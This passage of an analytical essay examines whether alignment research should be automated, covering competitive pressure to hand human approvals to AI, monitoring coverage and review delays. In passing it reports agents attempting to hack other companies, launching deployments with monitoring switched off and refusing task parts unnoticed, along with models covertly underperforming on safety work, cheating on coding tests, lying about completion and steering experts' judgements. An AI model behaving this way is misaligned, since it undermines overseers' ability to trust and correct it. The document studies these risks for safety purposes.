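Carlsmith also gives reasons to expect a smaller difference. Cheating and flattery by models slow capability research too, and companies have a strong financial interest in fixing them. Alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments, so a chip shortage might slow them less. If AI automated these experiments first, it could test a great many ways to check the conceptual part. The August study supports the first half of this plan, automating the experiments, because its agents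 reduced ten alignment failures that all already had benchmarks.

Another participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay pointed out a problem that more experiments may not solve. When an AI reviewer says something is missing from an analysis, people can usually check whether it is right, but they can't check a report that nothing is missing. Companies can therefore train a model to find faults more easily than they can tell whether it has found them all, which they need to know to approve an overall design.

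These objections weaken the case for full automation. A company might remove every human step and still speed up capabilities 8 times and alignment only 3 times, because poor measures, rather than people, would then limit alignment research. But the objections don't strengthen the case for working at a human pace, since people have the same poor measures and work more slowly. Dai concluded instead that society has to slow capability research through norms and laws, and Carlsmith largely agreed.

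Lermen also calculates how much output people would have to supervise. If 10,000 agents each wrote 1,000 tokens a second, they would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, a ten-thousandth as much, so they could not check everything. People with design authority could work from summaries, but AI would have to write them, and people would need good reason to trust it. Providing that reason is one of the goals of alignment research, so full automation has the same problem, because AI would do the checking with even less human involvement.

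### Whether companies would use the speed for alignment

AI systems that do research will speed up alignment work only if companies assign them to it. One critic, writing in an online forum, expects that companies mostly won't. AI companies already employ many human researchers, but only a small minority work on safety. The critic thinks companies will divide their AI systems the same way, especially since the leading company will probably be only a few months ahead and will want to stay there. Companies might answer that today's models are not dangerous enough to justify a different split but that later ones will be. The critic would find this easier to believe if companies already gave safety more priority.

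A participant in the same discussion replied that a small share could be enough if it stays constant. Suppose a company has always spent 5 percent of its resources on alignment, and AI multiplies the work of both groups equally. Then a/c stays at 1, and the alignment work in the illustration still finishes on time. But if alignment was already falling behind under that split, speeding up both groups equally won't close the gap. Outsiders can't yet tell which case applies to Anthropic.

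This objection weakens the case for full automation as a remedy, because a company could automate everything and still do too little alignment research. It doesn't support keeping the research at human pace either, since a company that won't devote computing power to alignment is unlikely to give its reviewers more time.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, disputes an assumption behind many of these plans: that AI's abilities limit alignment research, so the research will speed up as models become more capable and more dangerous. The paper calls this the "big" version of the claim for automated alignment. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred from it that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that structural barriers are the main limit, and that progress depends on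 building institutional capacity.

If that is right, a company can't expect a better model to make up for years of neglected preparation. Removing human approvals would save time only where those approvals were causing the delay. If nobody at a company has the authority to delay a training run, the company would have trouble acting on a warning from either people or AI. The paper's argument therefore weakens the case for full automation more than the case for keeping people in charge of design. It does count against a slow, unprepared human process, but a company can train reviewers, settle who decides and agree on standards of evidence without handing the design over to AI.

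If researchers in the illustration completed one extra year's worth of alignment work before the acceleration began, the speed-up they needed afterwards would fall from eightfold to sixfold. People could then do up to a sixth of the original cycle, instead of an eighth, if the AI were fast enough.

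## How competition moves decisions from people to AI

A company that could meet its safety deadlines with people in charge might still hand their part of the work to AI, because a competitor might do so first. Pistillo and colleagues expect this to happen one function at a time, until no person has a required role in AI research. Their argument combines the arithmetic of bottlenecks, which would apply even to a company without competitors, with a claim about competition, which is harder to test.

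### How delegating one task leads to delegating the next

Suppose we divide the 100-day research cycle more finely, into 80 days of execution, 10 of review, 5 of direction-setting, and 5 of integration and authorization combined. The company hands these to AI in that order, and AI does each k times faster than people did.

| Latest function to go to AI | Cycle at k = 10 | Cycle at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
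| None | 100 days | 100 days |
| Execution | 28 days | 20.8 days |
| Review | 19 days | 10.9 days |
| Direction-setting | 14.5 days | 6 days |
| Integration and authorization | 10 days | 1 day |

AI takes over execution first because execution takes the most time and is what AI does best. At k = 10, review grows from a tenth of the cycle to more than a third. Anthropic has described this bottleneck in code review. Once AI takes over review too, the remaining human decisions take up more than half of the 19-day cycle. Anthropic already has an early form of that problem, since its employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

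In this example, the first step saves by far the most time, contrary to Pistillo and colleagues' claim that each further step yields a greater speed-up than the last. But any given step speeds up the cycle more the later the company takes it. Handing over integration and authorization saves roughly five days in every case. As the first step, it would have made the cycle only about 5 percent faster. As the last step, it makes the cycle 1.45 times faster at k = 10 and about 6 times faster at k = 100.

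Safety can also be a good reason to delegate some decisions. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI did not stop the run until 2.5 hours after that. A monitor that could stop the run itself would probably have been safer, but people would no longer have made that decision. Pistillo and colleagues expect long review times to push companies towards delegating such decisions.

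To work like a ratchet, this process must also be hard to reverse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives a reason it might be. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention (approval fatigue). Experienced developers start to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who rarely do a task themselves also lose the skill to judge it. By the time a company considers removing its reviewers, they may be catching so few problems that removing them seems to make no difference. To take the work back later, the company would have to retrain people.

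Much of the research on this comes from settings outside AI companies, such as essay writing and ordinary software development, so it is unclear how fast expert reviewers would lose their skills. Automation could also help reviewers. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave extensive logs, which can make an agent's work easier to audit than a person's.

### Two companies that would both rather keep people in charge

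Competition helps explain why a company would delegate a step that it considers valuable. Suppose two companies compete for a lead worth 100 units. Each can keep its human approval step or delegate it to AI. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of getting the lead. If only one delegates, its chance rises to 80 percent.

Each company that delegates also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a serious accident. An accident costs both companies 200 units, whichever of them causes it, so one company's decision to delegate costs each of them 20 units on average. These are the expected results:

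| | B keeps the step | B delegates it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the step** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| **A delegates it** | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

If B keeps the step, A gets 60 by delegating and 50 by keeping it. If B delegates, A gets 10 by delegating and nothing by keeping it. A does better by delegating in both cases, and so does B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, A and B end up with 10 each, although they would get 50 each if both kept the step.

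The numbers are made up, and other numbers would give a different result. Let V be the value of the lead, g the increase in a company's chance of getting it, p the added risk of an accident, and L what an accident costs that company. Delegating pays if

gV > pL

Here that is 30 against 20. If the lead were worth less than about 67 units, both companies would keep their approval steps. Pistillo and colleagues argue for a high value by quoting a May 2026 essay in which Anthropic expects an early advantage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". If competitors could catch up within months, the lead would be worth much less.

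The value of g depends on how much the human step slows a company down. Limited computing power reduces that delay. Delegating would not be worth the risk if it raised a company's chance from 50 percent to less than 70 percent.

The example also assumes that a company ignores most of the harm it causes. A counts its own loss of 200 units but not B's, and the table omits the public's losses. If each company had to bear more than 300 units of the losses from an accident it caused, neither would delegate. A company that expected an accident to be catastrophic for everyone would not delegate either, unless it thought its competitor was likely to cause the catastrophe anyway.

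Some evidence suggests that people at the companies would prefer the slower outcome. Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a company pausing alone would mostly change who is in front. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown, in the same week that the company described its progress on automating research. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. These statements are fairly weak evidence, because a company risks little by promising to slow down if everyone else does. They also concern the overall pace of development, and a company could slow down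 and still let AI make the decisions.

Seeing what the other company does would not be enough, since A would still gain by delegating if it saw that B had kept its step. Each company would have to make its restraint depend on the other's, so that they were choosing between 50 for both and 10 for both. That requires verification, and Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. An outsider would probably find it even harder to tell whether a person thought about an approval or just signed it.

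Competition makes verification harder. Anthropic told METR that the redactions in its October assessment were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

### Where Apollo Research's figures come from

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research present evidence that the process is already far along. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. People review less than 0.01 percent of what agents do inside the companies. Companies expect the process to be complete in 2027 or 2028. The researchers took all of this from the companies' own publications and made no measurements themselves.

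The 26 percent comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

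An AI system rated the work of AI systems using written records, which may miss decisions that people make in conversation. The scale also has only six levels, so if a lot of work was just below the level at which AI leads (AL4), a modest improvement could have moved much of it across the boundary in six months. The rise from 1 to 26 is evidence of rapid change, but the way people work may have changed more gradually than it suggests.

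In the same data, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was fully autonomous, so at least 64 percent was at AL3, where people still make the decisions and put the pieces together. As of August, that was by far the most common arrangement at Anthropic.

The figure of "less than 0.01 percent" for human review combines two companies' reports. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's account of its monitoring that a person reviewed between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its coding agents' sessions. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these reach a person. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, there must be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore review at most 0.0001 percent of Anthropic's transcripts, which is a hundredth of 0.01 percent.

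But this figure counts only dedicated safety review, and for Anthropic it covers only the company's most-used internal platform. It leaves out engineers who read their agents' code before merging it and researchers who question an agent's result. A comparable figure for all human checking would certainly be much higher, but nobody has published one.

Human review of a tiny share of transcripts may be enough. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents at work at any time, so even a hundred times as many reviews would cover almost none of their work. It matters more whether people review the right 50 transcripts. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before a person sees any, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review. Another system blocks dangerous actions before agents can carry them out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000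 of more than a billion agent decisions. That is over 20,000 actions, far more than people could have considered one by one.

The claim by Pistillo and colleagues that companies expect the process to be complete by 2028 has the weakest support. They count it as complete when no human step remains, and they cite two sources. One is an issue of the newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is not a company plan. The other is OpenAI's September report, which sets a March 2028 target of building an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". OpenAI could meet this target while people still set priorities and approved every training run. OpenAI also writes that its reasons for automating research don't mean it should necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

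Anthropic's published expectations don't fit the forecast well either. Anthropic describes three possible futures and thinks it is probably heading into the one where AI does much of the development while people still set research directions and judge results. It treats full recursive self-improvement as a separate scenario that is possible but not inevitable. The forecast of complete delegation by 2028 may prove right, but it is more Apollo Research's reading of the trend than what the companies have said they expect.

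### The decisions people still make

The companies' reports show that AI now does most of the execution and most of the safety monitoring, but they do not show that competition caused this. A company with no competitors would also let AI write its code if that was cheaper and faster. Anthropic expects its figures would shift if companies coordinated on a slower pace. That fits the competition argument, but it also fits almost any account in which companies currently move faster than they would like.

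Decision-making remains the least delegated function, so this part of the argument is still a prediction. As an early sign of change, Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's April study of weak-to-strong supervision, in which agents designed every experiment. However, they quote Anthropic as saying that direction-setting "was the only meaningful role a human played". People in that study therefore still made decisions, though only the most general ones.

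The evidence for the ratchet would be stronger if a company had promised to keep a human approval step and then dropped it soon after a competitor pulled ahead. Pistillo and colleagues describe no such case, and one would be hard to recognise because companies have made few specific promises. Anthropic stated in its November filing for a stock-market listing that it was considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions, but did not say which ones.

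Delegation could also happen without any change in the rules. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the actual influence over what happens. When agents prepare the options and the recommendation, the person who signs may have only formal authority. A company where most approvals worked this way could still truthfully report that people make all the important decisions. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which researchers secretly told each participant's AI agent which option to favour, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. It's hard to say how much of this was the agent's influence without knowing how often people would have chosen that option anyway.

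Commercial pressure can also sway human judgement when people still make the decisions themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If informed people can reasonably disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company in a race can choose the more convenient answer and still defend it.

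### What works against further delegation

The most reliable limit on this shift is probably that AI still makes some decisions badly. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, in both engineering and research. A company that let AI set its direction too early would waste computing power and fall behind. In the two-company example, bad decisions would lower g. If delegating raised a company's chance of getting the lead only from 50 to 65 percent, both companies would keep the human step out of self-interest.

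This brake is much weaker for safety approvals, where a mistake may go unnoticed for a long time. A company that lets AI choose directions too early therefore loses ground to competitors much sooner than one that delegates safety approvals too early. The brake also weakens as models improve. Anthropic's staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year.

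Failures by agents can either keep people involved or lead companies to rely more on AI. Companies still need people for work where agents often fail, such as writing inference code. Agents have also misbehaved. In 2026, agents from all the leading companies caused incidents outside their control, including attempts to hack other companies, and OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. Such incidents are a good reason for more review, but people can read so little of what agents do that companies will probably respond mostly by adding AI monitors, which moves review further away from people.

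Regulation could solve the two-company problem. A rule that made both companies keep their approval steps would leave each with 50 instead of 10, so both should welcome it if they trusted it to bind the other. Existing rules do much less. California and New York require transparency reports or safety frameworks, and two bills introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would let officials issue emergency orders. According to Pistillo and colleagues, existing and proposed rules mostly don't require companies to disclose how much they have delegated to AI, let alone limit it. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk uses of AI, as Mitchell and colleagues explain, but that is separate from who approves a company's next training run. A national rule also wouldn't bind competitors abroad.

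Liability raises L, the part of an accident's cost that falls on the company. It seems likely to help with moderate accidents, such as an agent that breaks into another firm's systems. It would help less with the worst ones, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and because it might be impossible to prove that a flaw in one model came from an approval given without real thought two generations earlier. Liability might even encourage such approvals, if a signature were enough to show a court that the company had been careful.

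Customers could also refuse to buy models from a company that let AI approve its own successors. But they see only the finished model and what the company chooses to disclose about the decisions behind it. They are therefore more likely to punish a company after an incident than to stop it from delegating those decisions beforehand. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, which could make that punishment faster, though investors may also reward the company for getting ahead.

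### Release deadlines and alignment research

This evidence is about AI research in general, and commercial pressure on alignment research may be weaker. Customers pay for more capable models, while a better theory of deception brings in little money by itself. A company may even benefit if a competitor finishes a piece of alignment research first and publishes it. Companies also have a special reason to be careful about delegating alignment research to AI. One of OpenAI's published misalignment reports concerns models covertly underperforming on safety research tasks, which would make AI-run alignment research untrustworthy.

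Yet delegation has started in the alignment work closest to product releases. AI agents generate data and environments for testing new models, then summarise and analyse the results. In the February 2026 safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand", and that they may rely on the model's help with tasks that affect the integrity of its own evaluations. AI now carries out much of the safety testing and does some of the review.

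Alignment research often spends less time waiting for chips than capability research does, so human delays may take up a larger share of its total time. These delays matter more to a company when they also hold up a product. Researchers who study an old model to learn how deception works can take an extra month without delaying a product, so competition gives the company little reason to hurry them.

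A company can't sell a new model until someone has integrated the safety evidence and approved the release. If this takes people three weeks and the company releases a model every six months, it takes up about 12 percent of the time between releases. If AI speeds up everything else and the company wants to release every six weeks, the same three weeks take up half. The pressure to delegate to AI is then greatest for the decisions that make up the overall design, even if the rest of alignment research can stay at a human pace.

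## What slower, human-paced integration protects against

The human decisions under most pressure from release deadlines are also a company's last chance to stop a flawed design before relying on it. A delay at that point may let someone find an error before later work depends on it. The company can also change its mind more easily, because it hasn't yet trained or released anything based on the design. And if a person has to approve the design, someone has to explain it in terms that person can follow, which can reveal a problem that no test was designed to detect.

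In the three-method defence against deception, an integrator who asked which models the agents had used to tune the detector would learn that the adversarial test used the same ones. Nobody would ask this simple question if the detector went into use as soon as it met its brief. The delay helps only if someone uses it to ask such questions. Waiting three weeks for a signature from someone who doesn't examine the design delays it without making it safer.

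Strictly requiring an explanation would hold back some good designs along with the bad ones, because developers rely on many methods that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

### How much work builds up between checks

As AI gets faster, more work can come to depend on an error before anyone notices it. Suppose agents run the 100-day research cycle without waiting for people, who check the overall design every 30 days. Each cycle has a 5 percent chance of introducing a grave flaw, and each builds on all the earlier ones, so a flaw undermines everything that follows. These numbers are illustrative:

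| AI speed factor k | Cycles between checks | Work between checks, at the old pace | Chance of at least one grave flaw | Average share of cycles that contain a flaw or rest on one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 300 days | 14% | 10% |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 days | 79% | 50% |

The agents make no more mistakes per cycle in the second row than in the first, but they complete ten times as many cycles before anyone checks their work. To get back to the first row's odds, people would have to check every three days. This calculation overstates the risk in real research, because automatic tests catch some flaws and not every result depends on all the earlier ones. If the agents waited for people to check each cycle, they would never build on an unchecked result, but at k = 100 the research would run 10.9 times slower than full automation.

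According to Webull's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in one case Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. In three days, agents working at ten times human speed can do what would take people a month.

The same report describes another error that was harder to undo. In at least 2.7 percent of training episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the model's written reasoning was accidentally included in the calculation of its rewards. Developers read this reasoning for signs of trouble, and rewarding it can teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks good. Anthropic aims to bring the figure below 0.1 percent in future training with new controls, but these can't change what the two models have already learned. Anyone who uses those models' reasoning as safety evidence has to allow for the error.

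### How honest research can produce false confidence

A company that automates alignment research could approve a dangerous model even if none of its AI systems tries to deceive it, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe a programme in which each generation of agents helps people study the next. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the new agent joins the research, which includes helping to assess its successor.

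Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about a convincing assessment with unnoticed errors than about a failure to find a way to align the next agent. The company would know about that failure, but the unnoticed errors would lead it to put a misaligned agent to work while believing the agent was safe.

Such errors can come from ordinary training, without any sabotage. Developers train agents partly on human approval, and people sometimes approve of wrong work when the task is hard to supervise. The agents learn to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly the ones people miss.

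Suppose 20 of every 100 results contain a serious error, and reviewers recognise 16 of those errors. If training on the reviewers' verdicts eliminated exactly these 16, only 4 results in 100 would still be wrong. The research would be much better, but the reviewers, who used to catch 80 percent of the errors, would now catch none. They might reasonably conclude from the apparently perfect record that they could review less. Real training would not separate the errors so neatly, but for the same reason a company can't take a fall in detected errors as proof that its reviewers still work well.

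AI agents may also make errors unlike the ones people make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and gives the file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not look for it, although it takes seconds to fix. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, and details that no reviewer would think to check could reveal that a test is a test.

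More time would help with mistakes like these if reviewers eventually learned what to look for. It would help much less if a method for aligning superintelligence depended on arguments people cannot follow at all, which Bowkis and colleagues also consider possible. A company that required an explanation people could understand would then have to reject the method, even if it was correct.

### Ten papers with one shared assumption

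Integration can go wrong even when every result is sound by itself. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how agents behave, they can all be misleading together.

Suppose, for illustration, that the company initially puts the chance that the agent is scheming at 20 percent. An agent that isn't scheming passes every paper's test, while a scheming agent passes each one half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes lower that estimate to about 0.02 percent.

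Now add a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes all ten tests. The odds of scheming after ten passes are

0.25 × (0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1) ≈ 0.025

or a chance of about 2.5 percent, a hundred times higher than before. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would leave it at 2.4 percent. Fast agents can easily supply the thousand papers, but the company would learn more from one good test of the theory.

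Shared weaknesses can be much harder to find than this one. Several papers may depend on one another as a group even though no two of them seem related. A new ability can also undermine many papers. For example, if an agent learned to influence its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't would become doubtful. The company could keep its assessment manageable by basing it on a few key papers, but it would then rely on the judgement of whoever selected them, and that might be an agent.

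Human researchers share assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Science often recovers from such mistakes because people keep testing and building on earlier results. In alignment, researchers may discover such a mistake only after a misaligned agent is in use. Delaying its use gives other researchers time to repeat the work or test its assumptions while a failure is still harmless.

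Bowkis and colleagues want developers to find ways to train agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time, because human judgement on those tasks is also flawed. They do not conclude that research should stay at a human pace.

Their case is also argued rather than measured. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed such tasks in 29 percent of samples. Because testers caught those cases, the results show that models produce misleading work, but not how often it goes unnoticed. In the August study of ten alignment failures, the automatic check missed a drop in instruction-following, which is a milder example of an error that got through.

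### When a delay is worth its risk

A simple rule compares the benefit of waiting with its cost. Let f be the chance that a design has a grave flaw, and d the chance that people find the flaw during the delay and the company fixes it. Let r be the risk that each month of waiting adds, for example because alignment falls further behind capabilities or a less careful competitor gets ahead. A delay of t months pays if

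f × d > r × t

The longest delay worth having is therefore f × d / r. The values here are illustrations, not estimates:

| Chance of a grave flaw | Chance people catch it | Added risk per month | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 0.5 percentage points | 4 months |
| 5% | 5% | 0.5 percentage points | 2 weeks |
| 1% | 40% | 0.5 percentage points | 3.5 weeks |
| 5% | 40% | 2 percentage points | 1 month |

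The rule treats a missed flaw and the harm from waiting as equally bad. If a missed flaw would be twice as bad, the company could wait twice as long. The catch rate should count only flaws that a quick automated review would have missed. AI reviewers can do a lot of checking in the same few weeks, so human reviewers add the most where their blind spots differ from the AI's.

The best delay is usually shorter than the longest one that is still worthwhile, because reviewers tend to find the easier flaws first. Suppose they would eventually catch 40 percent of grave flaws, and each month they find about 63 percent of the catchable ones that remain. In the table's first row, the best delay is then about six weeks, which gives the reviewers a 30 percent chance of catching a grave flaw if there is one. After that, waiting adds more risk than it removes, and by the end of the fourth month the delay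 is no better than not waiting at all.

Companies do sometimes wait, as OpenAI did when it paused training for two weeks before releasing its model Astra and kept a larger run on hold. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who was told by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". With r at 0.5 percentage points a month, a two-week pause adds 0.25 points of risk. Because the company had already seen signs of trouble, f was presumably well above 5 percent. If it was 25 percent, the pause was worthwhile as long as people had at least a 1 percent chance of catching and fixing the flaw. These numbers are still invented, but with them a short pause after a warning looks worthwhile even if the reviewers are poor.

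Routine delay with no warning sign is harder to justify, and the case for it depends heavily on d. The argument about training on approval therefore weakens the case for human review as well as the case for full automation. In the example with 100 results, f fell from 20 to 4 percent, but d fell from 80 percent to zero. No delay would then be worthwhile, even though one result in 25 would still be wrong. People would need a check the agents had not learned to satisfy, and finding one would also take time.

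### Slow approvals and slow stops

A human pace adds safety only if nothing dangerous happens while people think. If a training run can't start without approval, an extra day of review delays the company by a day, but if an agent is already misbehaving, the extra day gives it more time to cause harm.

In the incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the run continued for 2.5 hours after a person began reviewing it. Those 2.5 hours were almost 90 percent of the time it took to stop the agent. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to dismiss a flag as a false alarm or pause the activity within 30 minutes, according to Pistillo and colleagues. At ten times human speed, an agent can do about three working days of human work in 2.5 hours.

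One incident can't establish how fast OpenAI usually reacts, and stopping a run may have needed more than one person's decision. Anthropic's reviewers are even slower, almost always reviewing a flagged transcript within a week, or within a few days for a newly deployed model. That may be fast enough for learning what a model tends to do, but it is far too slow for interrupting the model.

A surge of flags would make the wait longer. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags when people can handle about 50 a week, which is how many transcripts people review at Anthropic. Clearing them would take 100 weeks, or nearly two years. In the queueing model, this corresponds to a team whose requests far exceed its capacity.

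The two-year figure is a worst case, though. Anthropic's reviewers handle 50 flags in an ordinary week, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company could probably speed up in an emergency. AI systems already filter Anthropic's much larger weekly total down to those 50. So 5,000 more flags would overwhelm the reviewers only if they could no longer trust the filter or if most of the flags were serious.

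People also don't have to read every flag to discover a problem. If one flag in 20 pointed to a serious problem, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them 92 percent of the time, so a single week's reviews would probably be enough to justify a stop. If only one in a thousand did, the chance would be about 5 percent. A small review team will therefore probably miss a rare problem, and a company that needs to catch rare problems can't rely on human reading alone.

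### How much of the decision is the person's own

A long review protects a company only if people use it to form their own judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions when an agent does the work. The study behind it, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested that assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what caused what.

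Each specialist spent about an hour analysing data with Anthropic's coding agent. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether an advisory service had made its farms more productive, and whether to expand the service or end it. The specialists had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The specialists didn't know this, and the agent was instructed to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

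The specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. A coin flip had picked that option, so specialists choosing independently would have agreed with it half the time. The result is what we would see if the agent settled 72 percent of the choices and the specialists made the other 28 percent independently, agreeing with it on half of those.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its assigned preference there shifted people's answers by about 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Though exploratory, this second analysis points to a real danger for integration: a person can resist an agent's advice about whether to approve a design and still reach a conclusion shaped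 by the agent's influence on earlier, smaller choices.

Asking people to explain their approvals might not reveal this. More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They could justify their choices in a way other people could follow, but 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a related bias called anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. But deciding first did not fully protect the specialists. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent argued against them than when it agreed with them.

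The 14 percent figure doesn't measure how often people catch an agent's errors, because both options were defensible and a specialist who followed the agent made no mistake. Many may simply have found its argument persuasive. A safety committee with several weeks and a reason to be suspicious might also be more independent than an analyst with an hour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though an effect this large probably doesn't depend on that.

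Keeping agents away from reviewers would also have a drawback. IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026) reports that 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had severe flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. The agent seems to have prevented many ordinary errors while strongly influencing the choices that had no single right answer. If every reviewer consults the same agent, it pushes them all in the same direction, and five reviewers who agree may provide little more evidence than one. The researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety reviews.

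### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A company can estimate how much its reviewers catch by planting errors and counting how many they find. Even a small test would be useful for the break-even rule. Of 20 planted flaws, reviewers who catch 40 percent would find eight on average, and reviewers who catch 5 percent would find one. In the illustration, the higher catch rate would justify a delay of up to four months, and the lower rate up to two weeks.

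Other industries already test their checks with planted cases. Pistillo and colleagues note that US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how often they spot them. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows and the laboratory doesn't. For AI companies, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all agent activity and counting those that both AI monitors and people miss. A company could also slip flawed proposals into the decisions it reserves for people and measure how often people reject them.

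Apollo Research has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

The closest parallel in alignment research is probably an exercise in which Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. That is encouraging, but the teams had only one model to investigate and knew they were taking part in an exercise. An integrator has to notice a problem among many results that all look fine, without any hint that there is one.

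*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about how to tell whether automated alignment will fail, proposes a test closer to that situation. Safety researchers would receive faulty AI outputs, or a faulty model, without knowing it. If they missed fairly simple flaws, we shouldn't expect them to find complicated ones, though finding the simple flaws wouldn't prove that they would find complicated ones. The post's author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that a similar one might.

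A company could also test whether people check a flawed safety result more or less closely when told that an AI system, rather than a person, produced it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, giving education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score and telling them that either a person or an AI system had assigned it.

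It could also vary who leads the review. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), 288 researchers in 103 teams checked the reproducibility of social science findings. Teams that used ChatGPT as a helper did better than teams led by ChatGPT, but no better than teams without AI. This is some evidence for keeping people in charge of checking, although today's agents are much more capable than what those teams used.

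People can only plant errors they can think of, so planted errors are a poor test for mistakes that no person would think of. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research papers, and another team looks for them with help from other agents. These errors may resemble real agent mistakes more closely, though the errors an agent plants on request may still differ from those it makes by accident. Some of the planted errors should also be in how the papers fit together, so that the test covers integration.

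People also look harder when they suspect a test, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high. Planting errors often could help keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find. It might also slow the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe, which the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983.

A test of this kind could also measure the value of the delay. A company could give some teams a day and others a month to review the same papers, with the same planted flaws. If the teams with a month found many more flaws, the company would know roughly how much safety the extra time added. If they found no more, the company could approve its designs a month earlier without losing any safety.

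## Ways to keep human decisions without falling behind

A company that wants people to stay in charge of its alignment designs can reduce the disadvantage of slower decisions in several ways. It can leave people a smaller share of the work, or give them better evidence so they make better decisions in the same time. It can also push for slower capability development, so that human speed matters less. Most proposals mainly do one of these, and some make another harder.

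### Reserving a short list of decisions

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which consequential decisions they commit to reserving for people. AI could then do everything else. If people in the 100-day cycle kept only one of their ten days, for approvals, the cycle at k = 100 would take about 2 days instead of 10.9, compared with 1 day under full automation.

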